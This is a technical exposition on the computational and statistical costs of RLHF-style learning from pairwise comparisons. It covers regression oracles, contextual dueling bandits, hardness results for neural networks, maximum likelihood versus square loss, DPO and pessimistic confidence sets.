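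The proof rests on an inequality that holds in each round, whatever the predictions and the true rewards:

expected shortfall ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) · expected squared prediction error.

In the example the right side is 0.3 + 0.19 = 0.49, comfortably above 0.21. Summed over all rounds, the squared errors come to roughly Reg_Sq(T), and a γ of about √(KT/Reg_Sq(T)) balances the two terms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret is then at most

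4√(KT · Reg_Sq(T)) + 8√(KT · log(2/δ)).

The reward class enters this bound only through Reg_Sq(T), so the oracle does all the generalizing from one context to another. For a finite class, Reg_Sq(T) can be as low as twice the logarithm of the number of functions. With three actions, a million rounds and a trillion functions, the first term is then about 0.05 of reward per round. But the oracle that achieves this Reg_Sq(T) stores a weight for each of the trillion functions.

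### Regression on comparisons

Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, apply least squares to comparisons by regressing the outcome. The learner picks two actions a and b, and the outcome is +1 if a wins and −1 if b wins. If a wins 75% of the time, the average outcome is 0.5. The oracle therefore fits a function that predicts the average outcome from the context and both actions. Unlike in the method of Wang and colleagues, the labeller doesn't have to judge the same pair many times.

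The fitted function describes preferences directly, so the labeller's preferences needn't follow the Bradley-Terry formula or even be transitive. If preferences are cyclic, there may be no best action, so Saha and Krishnamurthy instead measure best-response regret, the margin by which an opponent who knew the true preferences could beat the learner's two picks on average. A learner whose picks both follow a Nash equilibrium has zero regret.

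In each round the algorithm collects the predictions for all pairs in a K × K table Ŷ, and looks for probabilities p such that every action i satisfies

Σ_b Ŷ[i,b] · p_b + (2/γ) · (1/p_i) ≤ 5K/γ.

The sum is the predicted margin by which action i beats a random draw from p. The second term grows as p_i shrinks, so no action can become too rare. Suppose action A is predicted to beat both B and C 75% of the time, B and C are evenly matched, and γ = 60. The limit is then 0.25. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 satisfy all three conditions. Probabilities of 0.92, 0.04 and 0.04 fail because they explore B and C too little. Equal probabilities fail because A beats the mixture by too much.

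A solution exists whenever γ is at least 2K. If the opponent had to commit to a mixture first, the learner could copy it, which would make the expected margin zero. The minimax theorem implies that the learner can do as well without knowing the opponent's choice. The algorithm draws both actions independently from p. Its regret is at most √(5KT · Reg_Sq(T)) once T is at least 4K · Reg_Sq(T).

The search for p is a convex problem with K unknowns, which takes time polynomial in K. So the equilibrium computation for general preferences is easy when there are few actions. Realizability still matters. Saha and Krishnamurthy show that the usual proof techniques for agnostic bandits don't carry over to comparisons, and leave open whether another oracle-efficient method could achieve regret of order √T.

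### A million actions

SquareCB needs a prediction for every action, which means 1,048,576 predictions per round in the twenty-token problem. The algorithm for comparisons needs one for every pair of actions, or about 550 billion per round. Each prediction may be fast, but each additional token doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

The number of labels needed also grows with the number of actions, K. If Reg_Sq(T) is at least 1, Saha and Krishnamurthy's theorem gives no useful guarantee until the labeller has judged more than four million pairs, and it needs over 500 million to guarantee an average regret of 0.1. A tighter proof could not remove this dependence on K, because Foster and Rakhlin note that any algorithm that works with every regression oracle must have regret that grows with √K, up to logarithmic factors. So a learner with a huge number of actions has to assume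 something about how the actions' rewards are related.

*Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces* (Zhu, Foster and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the reward is ⟨φ(x,a), g(x)⟩, where φ is a known list of d features and g is learned and may be a neural network. Instead of a list of actions, it uses an *action-optimization oracle*, which takes a context x and any vector θ and returns the action with the largest ⟨φ(x,a), θ⟩.

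The main algorithm, SpannerIGW, explores only about d actions, chosen so that every other action's features are a linear combination of theirs with bounded coefficients. To find them, it starts with d actions and swaps one for another whenever the swap noticeably increases the volume their feature vectors span. It searches for each swap by calling the oracle repeatedly. Its regret is of order d√(T · Reg_Sq(T)), regardless of the number of actions.

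An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the number of actions was the wrong thing to count. They added 1,024 copies of the last action to a task with 311 actions. SquareCB's average reward fell by about a third because it kept exploring the copies, while SpannerIGW's didn't change. Chat responses contain many near-copies, since most answers can be reworded in many ways.

Using the new oracle can take a lot of computation. SpannerIGW calls it on the order of d³ times per round, multiplied by logarithmic factors. Language models often represent text by vectors with a few thousand entries, and for d = 4,000, d³ alone is 64 billion. A simpler version, SpannerGreedy, needs about d² log d calls per round but has somewhat higher regret. If the features don't depend on the context, it can choose its exploratory actions once and reuse them. Zhu and colleagues ran SpannerGreedy on a dataset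 with 2.8 million actions and 800 features, and one setting took 160 milliseconds per example. But those actions were item tags on a fixed list, which a program can store and index in advance.

Whether a single call is fast depends on the features. Zhu and colleagues list matchings, spanning trees and assignments among the problems with polynomial-time solvers. Strings of tokens can go either way:

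- With one feature per position, the oracle chooses each token separately, which takes 20 easy decisions in the twenty-token problem.
- With features for neighboring tokens only, it can work from left to right and keep just two candidates, the best string so far that ends in 0 and the best that ends in 1.
- With features for all pairs of positions, it has to solve the maximum-cut problem from the previous section, which is NP-hard.

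The features in a neural reward model usually depend on the whole response at once, and nobody knows a general way to maximize over them without search. The oracle must also accept any θ, including directions that arise only when the algorithm looks for exploratory actions and are very different from a fitted reward.

*Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (2022) avoids maximization and assumes only a sampler that draws actions from a fixed base distribution. The learner then competes with a smoothed benchmark instead of the best action, as *Interactive Machine Learning* explains. This benchmark is meaningfully weaker than the best action under reward A from the twenty-token problem, because it can't put all its weight on the one good response.

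### Which classes have a provable solver?

Foster and Rakhlin collect regret bounds for several classes, shown here up to constant factors:

| Reward class | Method | Reg_Sq(T) |
|---|---|---|
| N functions | one weight per function | log N |
| Linear, d features | Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster | d log(T/d) |
| Linear or kernel, any number of features | online gradient descent | √T |
| σ of a linear function | GLMtron | √T |

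A kernel class consists of functions that are linear in a possibly infinite list of features, which the algorithm handles through a similarity function. The last row covers Bradley-Terry comparisons with linear rewards, because the first response wins with probability σ(⟨θ, φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂)⟩). The squared error isn't convex in θ here, but GLMtron still comes close to the true probabilities if the model is realizable. A second-order version has regret of order d log T/c², where c is the smallest slope of σ. For reward gaps between −1 and 1, c is about 0.197, so the 1/c² factor is about 26. That increase is moderate, and least squares is a mild assumption for these classes.

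Zhu and colleagues concede that neural networks may have no such guarantee. The hardness theorems come in two kinds, depending on whether the solver must return a network from the class.

**Proper fitting is NP-hard.** The simplest network, a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), computes max(0, ⟨w,x⟩) for a weight vector w. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) proves that it is NP-hard to find the w with the smallest squared error on a given dataset, or even to get within a large factor of that error. If some w fits perfectly, a linear program can find one, because each label y gives a linear constraint, ⟨w,x⟩ = y if y is positive and ⟨w,x⟩ ≤ 0 if y is 0. With two or more ReLUs, finding the weights is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists.

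These theorems matter for algorithms that need the exact minimizer within the class. SquareCB and the algorithm for comparisons use only predictions, so an improper solver would work just as well and may be faster. For a single ReLU with bounded weights and inputs, improper learning to within error ε takes time exponential in 1/ε. Goel and colleagues show that proper learning takes time exponential in 1/ε², under a new but plausible hypothesis about finding dense parts of graphs. At ε = 0.1, the exponents are 10 and 100, up to constants.

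**Improper fitting is hard if certain codes are secure.** Applebaum, Barak and Xiao proved that the standard types of reduction can't show improper learning to be NP-hard without implying something that complexity theorists consider very unlikely, as Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) recall in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*. Most hardness proofs therefore rely on cryptographic assumptions.

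With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a bit, but only the owner of the secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore generate any number of training examples by encrypting random bits and pairing each ciphertext with its bit. If some network in the class computes the decryption, the examples are realizable. A solver that predicts the bit for new ciphertexts breaks the encryption, whatever kind of function it returns. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys results of this type.

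Intersections of halfspaces, functions that test whether an input satisfies many linear inequalities at once, are a well-known hard case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that with n inputs and n^ε inequalities, for any constant ε > 0, improper learning is hard under assumptions about lattices (regular grids of points in high dimension). *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) shows that a network with one hidden layer can represent k such inequalities with only 2k ReLUs, so small networks are hard to learn as well. This complicates the case against classification oracles, because Foster and Rakhlin cite the same theorem, by Klivans and Sherstov, when they call cost-sensitive classification intractable for simple classes. Switching to regression helps with linear functions, but it doesn't make these networks any easier to learn.

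*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) gives a similar hardness result for decision trees. It assumes that no fairly fast algorithm can tell noisy linear equations from random numbers, and shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can then learn trees with N leaves on N yes-or-no inputs, even if the algorithm may output something other than a tree. The result is about classification, but it also applies to regression, because rounding the outputs of a regression with small squared error to 0 or 1 gives an accurate classifier.

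*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proves the most directly relevant theorem, which is about least squares itself. The inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution, and each label is the output of a network with one hidden layer plus a little Gaussian noise. If a polynomial-time algorithm could predict these labels even slightly better than always guessing their average, a quantum computer could approximate the shortest vector in a lattice, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The proof uses labels that follow a wave along one hidden direction in the input space. With 1,000 inputs, the wave goes through at least 63 cycles per unit of distance, so a guess that is slightly off the right direction soon falls out of phase with it. The obstacle is computation, since a network with polynomially many weights doesn't need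 an enormous amount of data.

Blanc and colleagues found a way to use NP-hardness by limiting the number of samples. They start from a logical formula with n variables and use an error-correcting code to store its solution in a longer string. The function to learn reveals one bit of this string for each informative input. A single informative example also reveals the formula, so a learner with unlimited time can solve it and work out the whole function. A fast learner must see most of the bits first. If solving such formulas takes exponential time, a slow learner needs only a constant number of samples, while every fast learner needs a number proportional to n. They prove a similar result for online learning. A theorem that combines the smallest possible label count with an efficient oracle may therefore rest on incompatible assumptions.

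### Is real data easier?

The usual reply is that people routinely train neural networks successfully, and that preference data doesn't consist of ciphertexts. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes this point about its own theorem, whose hard distribution doesn't resemble natural images or language. The reply is good but limited. A worst-case theorem rules out a solver that works for every network and every dataset in some family, but a developer needs only one that works on human comparisons. Reward models also usually start from a trained language model. If training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features, fitting it is a linear problem and the guarantees in the table apply, although realizability is then harder to believe.

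On the positive side, *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) proves regret bounds for online regression with neural networks and uses them in SquareCB. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, efficient guarantees of this kind must exclude the hard cases through conditions on the data or the network. One would have to check that a real reward model meets those conditions.

The reply still relies on the unknown properties of natural data mentioned in the previous section. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) shows that any explanation of why learning succeeds must combine assumptions about the input distribution and the target function. For some simple target functions, the gradient carries almost no information about the target even when the input distribution is smooth, and a natural class of algorithms, such as gradient descent on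 data rescaled to have uniform variance, fails on some input distributions even when the target function is well-behaved. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) adds that most networks with randomly drawn weights are hard to learn, and *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) finds hard cases among data that lie on a lower-dimensional surface, as many researchers believe natural data do.

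Accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence for the online guarantee, which must cover responses that the algorithm picks because the current fit rates them highly. SquareCB also needs a value for Reg_Sq(T) to set γ, and nobody can supply a proven value for a large neural network.

A developer also cannot measure the regret directly, because that would require knowing the error of the best function in the class. Label noise makes this error hard to guess. Suppose the oracle predicts the probability that the first response wins, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Even the true probabilities then have an average squared error between 0.197 and 0.25, depending on how far apart the rewards are. Always predicting 50% gives exactly 0.25. For two strings that differ in one token under reward B, the true probabilities give about 0.2498, so the two predictors look almost the same on a loss curve.

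## Is maximum likelihood over a reward class any harder?

Maximum likelihood is about as easy to compute as least squares for linear rewards, and no easier than least squares for neural networks. The main complication is that a good fit gives accurate win probabilities, but the rewards can still have large errors when some responses are much better than others.

### A concave problem for linear rewards

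The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood of a reward function r on n comparisons is

ℓ(r) = Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ,yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ,yᵢ⁻)).

For linear rewards, the gap inside σ is ⟨θ, zᵢ⟩, where zᵢ is the winner's feature vector minus the loser's. The second derivative of log σ(u) is −σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is always negative, so each term of the log-likelihood is concave in θ, and so is the sum. Maximizing it over all θ of length at most B is therefore a convex program, and a solver can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. This is logistic regression without an intercept. For reward B in the twenty-token problem, it has 20 unknown weights.

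If some θ ranks every pair in the data correctly, doubling θ raises the likelihood, so the likelihood has no maximum without the limit B.

Unlike ridge regression, the problem has no closed-form solution. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one fit to T comparisons takes time of order T log T, because a solver needs about log T passes over the data. An algorithm that refits after every label therefore takes time of order T² log T. With 100,000 labels, even one pass per refit means reading about five billion comparisons. Li and colleagues replace the refit with a single update per label, using a quadratic approximation to summarize the older data, which makes the total time proportional to T.

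The solver doesn't have to be exact either. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) bounds the distance between the fitted weights and the true ones. The fitted weights have at least as high a likelihood as the true weights, and the log-likelihood bends downward at some minimum rate in every direction the data cover, so the fitted weights can't be far from the true ones in those directions. If the solver misses the maximum by ε, the same argument works with an extra term of ε.

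### What general classes lose

The log-likelihood is concave in the reward gaps for any class. But in a neural network the gaps aren't linear in the weights, so the likelihood as a function of the weights can have many local maxima, and there is no general guarantee of finding the global one. Zhu and colleagues show that with unlimited data the true reward function has the highest likelihood, because every other function falls short by an average KL divergence, which is never negative. Their error bound for smooth nonlinear rewards assumes that the solver finds the global maximum. Even then, the bound contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data, and they leave open how to remove it.

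Theorists can avoid that term by bounding the error in the predictions instead of the weights. The argument is short if the class is finite, with N candidates including the true one, and the comparisons are independent. Measure how wrong a candidate's win probabilities are by

h² = 1 − average of [√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))],

where p is the true probability that the first response wins, q is the candidate's prediction, and the average runs over pairs like those in the data. (This is the squared Hellinger distance.) After n comparisons, the square root of the candidate's likelihood divided by the truth's has an expected value of (1 − h²)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nh²). So the chance that the candidate fits at least as well as the truth is also at most e^(−nh²). Adding up these chances over all N candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the oracle's choice satisfies

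h² ≤ log(N/δ)/n.

The mean squared error of the win probabilities is at most 2h². With a trillion candidates, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the typical error is therefore at most about 8 percentage points.

Many theorems assume a finite class for this reason. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does so even though it also assumes linear rewards. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) covers infinite classes by replacing N with a bracketing number, the number of narrow bands needed to enclose every candidate's predictions. For d linear features, the logarithm of this number is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor.

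The argument doesn't show how to find the best candidate, so the search can take a very long time even when the bound on the number of labels is small. But a large class isn't always hard to search. A linear class with 4,000 features is equivalent to a finite class whose size has thousands of digits, yet it is easy to search because the likelihood is concave.

Assuming a finite class doesn't help much with neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights belongs to a finite class, but the natural logarithm of the class's size is about 11 billion, so the bound guarantees nothing useful until the learner has billions of comparisons. The cryptographic obstacles from the previous section also remain, because a learner that could estimate win probabilities accurately could solve the least-squares problem.

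### Accurate probabilities, inaccurate rewards

The bound on h² applies to an average over pairs like those in the data. In the twenty-token problem with reward A, suppose there is one candidate for each possible hidden string, and both responses are drawn from the reference model. A candidate with the wrong string makes errors only on pairs that contain that string or the true one, so its mean squared error is about 0.0000002. The candidate fits almost perfectly, but a policy that maximizes its reward gets no true reward.

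More data doesn't always help a policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which this policy falls short of the optimal one by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. A pessimistic estimate solves that problem, but it requires a confidence set built from the likelihood. The next section covers these sets.

Even on pairs that the data cover well, a small error in probability can mean a large error in reward. The slope of σ can be written as σ′(u) = 1/(2 + e^u + e^(−u)), which is smallest when the gap u is largest. If all reward gaps lie between −R and R, then for any two gaps u and v

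|u − v| ≤ κ · |σ(u) − σ(v)|, with κ = 1/min σ′ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

| Largest gap R | Win rate at that gap | κ | Probability error that guarantees a reward error of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 2 percentage points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 0.07 percentage points |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 0.0005 percentage points |

In the theorem of Zhan and colleagues, the number of labels required grows with κ². For the class of a trillion candidates, the argument above guarantees a typical reward-gap error of 0.1 after about 160,000 comparisons if R = 1, 140 million if R = 5, and 3 trillion if R = 10.

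The solver also has to be more precise when the reward gap is large. Near the truth, the average log loss rises by about half of σ′ times the squared error in the gap. An error of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.001 when the gap is 1, but only by about 0.0000002 when the gap is 10, which is too small to see on a loss curve.

Rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't avoid the problem, because a gap of 1 always means odds of e to 1 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Large gaps are also realistic. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions with a unique correct solution. If a labeller prefers the correct answer 99% of the time, the gap is about 4.6 and κ is about 101.

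The definition of κ varies between papers, which matters when comparing their theorems. Zhang and colleagues use the symbol for the smallest slope, not its inverse. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) lets rewards range from −S to S, so gaps reach 2S and κ exceeds 22,000 at S = 5. Zhu and colleagues use feature vectors of length at most L, and their main lemma has LB in the exponent where the proof has 2LB. The proof's version is safe because the difference of two feature vectors can be twice as long as either. At LB = 5, the two versions of κ differ by a factor of about 146.

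### Log loss or square loss?

Least squares can use the same comparisons if it fits the outcome, as in the algorithm of Saha and Krishnamurthy. Both losses then aim at the win probability. If the true probability is p and the prediction is q, the expected excess square loss is (p − q)², and the expected excess log loss is the KL divergence D between the two outcome distributions. They satisfy

2(p − q)² ≤ D ≤ κ(p − q)²,

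where the upper bound requires the predicted gap to stay between −R and R. In the realizable case, a log-loss oracle can therefore replace a square-loss oracle at no cost in accuracy. Going the other way can lose a factor of κ, which is tolerable at R = 1 and very expensive at R = 10. In the agnostic case neither guarantee carries over, because the two losses may favor different functions.

Suppose the true win rate is 99.9% and a model predicts 99%. On another pair, the true rate is 50% and the model predicts 50.9%. The square loss penalizes these errors equally, but the reward gap is off by 2.3 in the first case and by 0.04 in the second. The log loss penalizes the first error about 42 times as heavily as the second.

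This extra sensitivity reduces the number of labels needed. The squared error in the reward gap is on average at most π²κh², so the number of comparisons required by the likelihood bound grows with κ instead of κ². For the class of a trillion candidates, the requirement falls from 140 million comparisons to about 4.5 million at R = 5, and from 3 trillion to about 670 million at R = 10. At R = 1 the two bounds give nearly the same number.

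For linear rewards, maximizing likelihood is also simpler, since the log-likelihood is concave and doesn't need a special method such as GLMtron. But square loss doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula and is less sensitive to labelling mistakes. If a labeller picks the wrong response in a pair with a predicted reward gap of 10, the log loss is about 10, while the square loss can't exceed 1.

### Comparing responses of similar quality

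The factor κ describes the most lopsided pair, so a learner can reduce its effect by choosing more informative comparisons. Suppose two candidate responses have rewards 8 and 9 higher than a weak reference response. The first loses to the reference about 3 times in 10,000 and the second about once, so it takes thousands of labels to tell them apart. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen labels are enough.

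Chen and colleagues base their algorithm on this observation. They criticize methods that always draw the second response from the reference model, as the loop in the first section does. Their algorithm instead trains a policy to beat a fixed opponent, makes that policy the new opponent, and repeats about R times. While the opponent is weak, each stage increases reward by at least a constant amount. Once the opponent is good enough that reward gaps above it stay below 1, a shortfall in win rate converts into a shortfall in reward with a factor of only 20R.

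The resulting label count is of order dR⁷ log N/ε², the first bound for this problem that is polynomial in R. The proof assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features, though Chen and colleagues also describe an extension to more general classes. The high exponent makes the polynomial worse at R = 5, where R⁷ is about 78,000 and κ² is about 23,000. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and κ² is about 485 million. Chen and colleagues also ran ordinary iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with two ways of choosing pairs. After three rounds, the model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the starting model, a small difference in the predicted direction.

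A successful learner ends up comparing good responses with each other, so the gap between their rewards is near zero, where the slope of σ is 1/4. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use this to get a regret bound for linear rewards of order d√T + κd³, up to logarithmic factors, whereas earlier bounds multiplied d√T by κ. Li and colleagues get d√(κT) with their fast updates. Ben Yahmed and colleagues call the κd³ term lower-order, but with d = 10 and R = 10 it is about 22 million, and d√T doesn't exceed it until T reaches several trillion. However, their algorithm beat existing methods in simulations with 30 actions and 2,000 rounds, so the bound may be pessimistic. For general reward classes, the algorithm has to search a confidence set, and they leave an oracle-based version to future work.

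### DPO as a likelihood oracle

Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same likelihood to policies. Its oracle returns the policy π in a class Π that maximizes

Σᵢ log σ(β log[π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)] − β log[π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)]).

This is maximum likelihood with β log(π/π_ref) as the reward, so the argument for finite classes still works, with the number of policies in place of N. If Π consists of one Gibbs policy for each candidate reward, as in the analysis of Chen and colleagues, the number of policies equals N. The κ conversion also applies.

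DPO needs no separate policy-optimization step because it assumes that Π contains the Gibbs policy for the true reward and that a program can compute the probabilities in the formula. A language model easily satisfies the second assumption, since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The first assumption is much harder to check.

How much work DPO saves depends on Π. Xiong and colleagues take Π to be the class of Gibbs policies of linear rewards, which contains the right policy whenever the true reward is linear. The fit is then the same logistic regression as before, but it gives only a weight vector θ, so the sampling problem remains. If Π is a set of language models, sampling is routine, but the fit is no longer concave and Π may not contain the Gibbs policy.

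In the twenty-token problem with reward B and β = 0.05, the Gibbs policy sets each token to 1 independently with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. Any reasonable language model can represent this policy. If the reward instead has one feature for every pair of positions, as in the maximum-cut example, fitting the 190 weights is still easy. But for small enough β, the Gibbs policy puts almost all its probability on maximum cuts. If a small network could always represent this policy, and a fast solver could always find that network from comparisons, sampling from it would solve an NP-hard problem. So unless such problems have fast randomized algorithms, in the worst case either the class doesn't contain the policy or the solver is slow.

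*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with the two-step method, assuming an exact solver for each optimization problem. The rewards are linear in d_R features. The policies are log-linear, meaning π(y|x) is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of d_P features, and the class contains the Gibbs policy. For both methods, the KL penalty adds an error of order β times the divergence between the best policy and the reference model. With n comparisons, the remaining error is of order √(d_R/n) for the two-step method and d_P/(βn) for DPO. With 1,000 features of each kind, 100,000 comparisons and β = 0.05, these terms are 0.1 and 0.2, ignoring constants. If β is set to √(d_P/n), DPO's term becomes √(d_P/n), so the comparison then depends on whether rewards or policies need more features.

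If the true reward isn't linear, the two-step method has an additional error that more data doesn't remove. DPO's additional error is β times a divergence between the best log-linear policy and the true Gibbs policy, and Nika and colleagues argue that lowering β can control it. But a lower β increases d_P/(βn) and slows the solver. In their analysis of gradient descent on the DPO loss, the optimization error after t steps is of order (1 − β/n)^t/β. With 100,000 comparisons and β = 0.05, this bound takes about two million steps within a single oracle call to fall by a factor of e.

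## What does it cost to search all rewards that fit the data?

Maximum likelihood returns one reward function, but many others usually fit the comparisons almost as well. If nobody can collect more labels, theorists usually want the policy that does best under the least favorable of these functions. For linear rewards and a short list of responses, finding this policy is a convex problem. For neural networks, it is one optimization nested inside another, and the known methods for avoiding this nested problem need more labels, lose the guarantee or call an oracle many times.

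### From one reward to a confidence set

Suppose rewards lie in [0,1] and 10,000 labels compare response A with response B. A wins 62% of them, which suggests a reward gap of about 0.49. In one further label, C beats B. The likelihood increases with C's lead over B, so the best fit sets that lead to 1, the largest the class allows. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward then always answers C, based on one noisy label. Giving C the same reward as B would lower the log-likelihood by just 0.38.

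A confidence set contains every reward function whose log-likelihood is within some slack ζ of the best. For a finite class of N candidates, setting ζ to log(N/δ) keeps the true reward function in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because the ratio of a candidate's likelihood to the true function's has an expected value of 1, so it exceeds N/δ with probability at most δ/N. The probability that this happens for any of the N candidates is therefore at most δ. For a trillion candidates and δ = 0.05, the slack is about 31, regardless of the number of labels.

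With this slack, A's reward exceeds B's by at least 0.33 for every function in the set, while C's can fall below B's, so the cautious choice is A. The drawback, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out, is that a cautious learner avoids responses about which the data provide little information, even if their true value is high. Here it avoids C, which may be the best of the three responses.

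### FREEHAND, line by line

Zhan and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called FREEHAND. Applied to language models, its four lines are:

1. Take the comparisons, a slack ζ and a baseline distribution μ over responses.
2. Call a maximum-likelihood oracle once to find the best-fitting reward function r̂.
3. Define the confidence set as all r in the class whose log-likelihood is at least that of r̂ minus ζ.
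4. Return the policy π that maximizes the minimum, over all r in the set, of E_π[r] − E_μ[r].

Line 3 requires almost no computation because it gives a test for membership without listing the members. Line 4 subtracts the baseline because labels only reveal differences between rewards.

Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution of one of the two responses in each pair as the baseline. With high probability, the returned policy is then at least as good as those responses are on average. The baseline scores 0 under every reward function, so the policy with the best worst-case score must score at least 0 under every reward function in the set searched, including the true one.

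### What the labels guarantee

With high probability, FREEHAND's policy falls short of any chosen target policy by at most a constant times

C · κ · √(log(N/δ)/n),

where n is the number of comparisons, N is the size or bracketing number of the class, and κ is the conversion factor from the previous section. The new quantity C describes how well the data cover the target. It is the largest possible ratio between a candidate's error in the target's score and its typical error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs.

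With the recommended baseline, C² is at most the highest ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the data. If the data come from the reference model and the target is the optimal policy, this maximum is called the coverage coefficient, C_cov.

C² can be much smaller than C_cov. In the twenty-token problem, if the target policy always returns the best string and both responses in each pair come from the uniform reference model, C_cov is 1,048,576 under both rewards. C² is about 262,000 under reward A with one candidate for each possible hidden string. It is 10 under reward B with linear rewards that have one weight per token. Apart from the size of the class, the bound requires about 26,000 times as many labels under A as under B.

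Zhan and colleagues first show that the set contains the true reward function and that every member accurately predicts the reward gaps in the data. Let V(π) be the worst-case score of π. The returned policy's true score is at least its V, because the true reward function is in the set, and its V is at least the target's V, because line 4 maximizes V. The shortfall is therefore at most the difference between the target's true score and the target's V. This difference involves only the target policy, so the data don't have to cover other policies.

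Both steps of this chain depend on the solver. If the inner search does not find the least favorable reward function, the computed V is too high, and the true score may be lower than the computed one.

Zhan and colleagues call the last line "computationally hard in general". The outer maximum ranges over all policies, and for neural networks the inner minimum ranges over a nonconvex set. Neither a maximum-likelihood oracle nor a policy-optimization oracle solves this problem in a single call, and the theorem assumes that the solution is already available.

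Even an exact solution to the search can be of little use. Suppose the hidden string of reward A hasn't appeared after 1,000 comparisons. The confidence set then still includes every possible string, and a policy's worst-case score depends on the string it produces least often. The uniform distribution maximizes this score, so an exact solver returns the reference model unchanged.

### An ellipsoid for linear rewards

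For linear rewards, the inner minimum has a formula, which Zhu and colleagues use in their pessimistic version of maximum likelihood. Let θ̂ be the fitted weights. Let M be the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the comparisons, where zᵢ is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix if needed. Their confidence set contains all weights θ with

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ M (θ − θ̂)) ≤ ρ,

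where ρ is of order κ√(d/n) for d features. This is an ellipsoid around θ̂. It is narrow in directions where the compared responses differ a lot, and long in directions where they hardly differ.

Let u be the policy's average feature vector minus the baseline's, so that the score under θ is ⟨θ, u⟩. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the smallest score in the ellipsoid is

⟨θ̂, u⟩ − ρ√(uᵀM⁻¹u).

This is the estimated score minus a penalty for relying on directions that the data cover poorly. The formula ignores the reward class's limit on the length of θ, but this can only lower the minimum, so the estimate remains pessimistic.

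Under reward B with random pairs, M is half the identity matrix. The reward of the string of twenty 1s is 0.5 higher than the average string's. The square root in the formula is about 3.2, and with 200,000 comparisons, ρ is about 0.05, ignoring constants. The penalty is then about 0.16, which leaves a worst-case lead of about 0.34.

The formula takes little computation. For 4,000 features, inverting M takes on the order of 64 billion operations, which a laptop can finish in seconds, and the learner has to do it only once. In the four-action problem from the previous section, where plain maximum likelihood fails, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

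### Why pessimism is easier than optimism

The worst-case score is a linear function of u minus a norm, so it is concave. The average feature vectors that policies can achieve form a convex set, because mixing two policies mixes their averages. Pessimism therefore maximizes a concave function over a convex set, so every local maximum is global.

Optimism changes the minus sign to a plus, so the best-case score is convex in u. It reaches its maximum at an extreme point of the set, and the set can have exponentially many extreme points.

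An example with one feature shows the difference. The feature equals 1 for one response and −1 for another, and the baseline mixes the two equally, so u can range from −1 to 1. Suppose θ̂ = 0.1 and the penalty is 0.3|u|. The worst-case score, 0.1u − 0.3|u|, peaks at u = 0, so the pessimistic learner keeps the equal mixture. The best-case score, 0.1u + 0.3|u|, is 0.4 at u = 1 and 0.2 at u = −1. A hill-climbing search that starts at u = −0.5 ends at u = −1 and misses the higher score at u = 1.

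In the twenty-token problem with one feature per token, the achievable averages form a box with 1,048,576 corners. Pessimism has 20 unknowns, the probabilities of a 1 at each position, and ordinary convex optimization finds them. Optimism can be as hard as maximum cut, even though finding the string with the highest fitted reward takes only 20 separate decisions. Suppose the labels favor neither token at any position, so that θ̂ = 0. The optimistic learner must then find the corner with the largest uᵀM⁻¹u. Suitable data can make M⁻¹ the matrix of any given graph plus a multiple of the identity. The identity term contributes equally at every corner, so the best corner is a maximum cut of the graph.

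Pessimism has this advantage only if the penalty applies to the policy's average features. Subtracting a separate penalty from each response's reward produces an ordinary reward function. The best policy for that function is a single string, and finding it can again require solving maximum cut.

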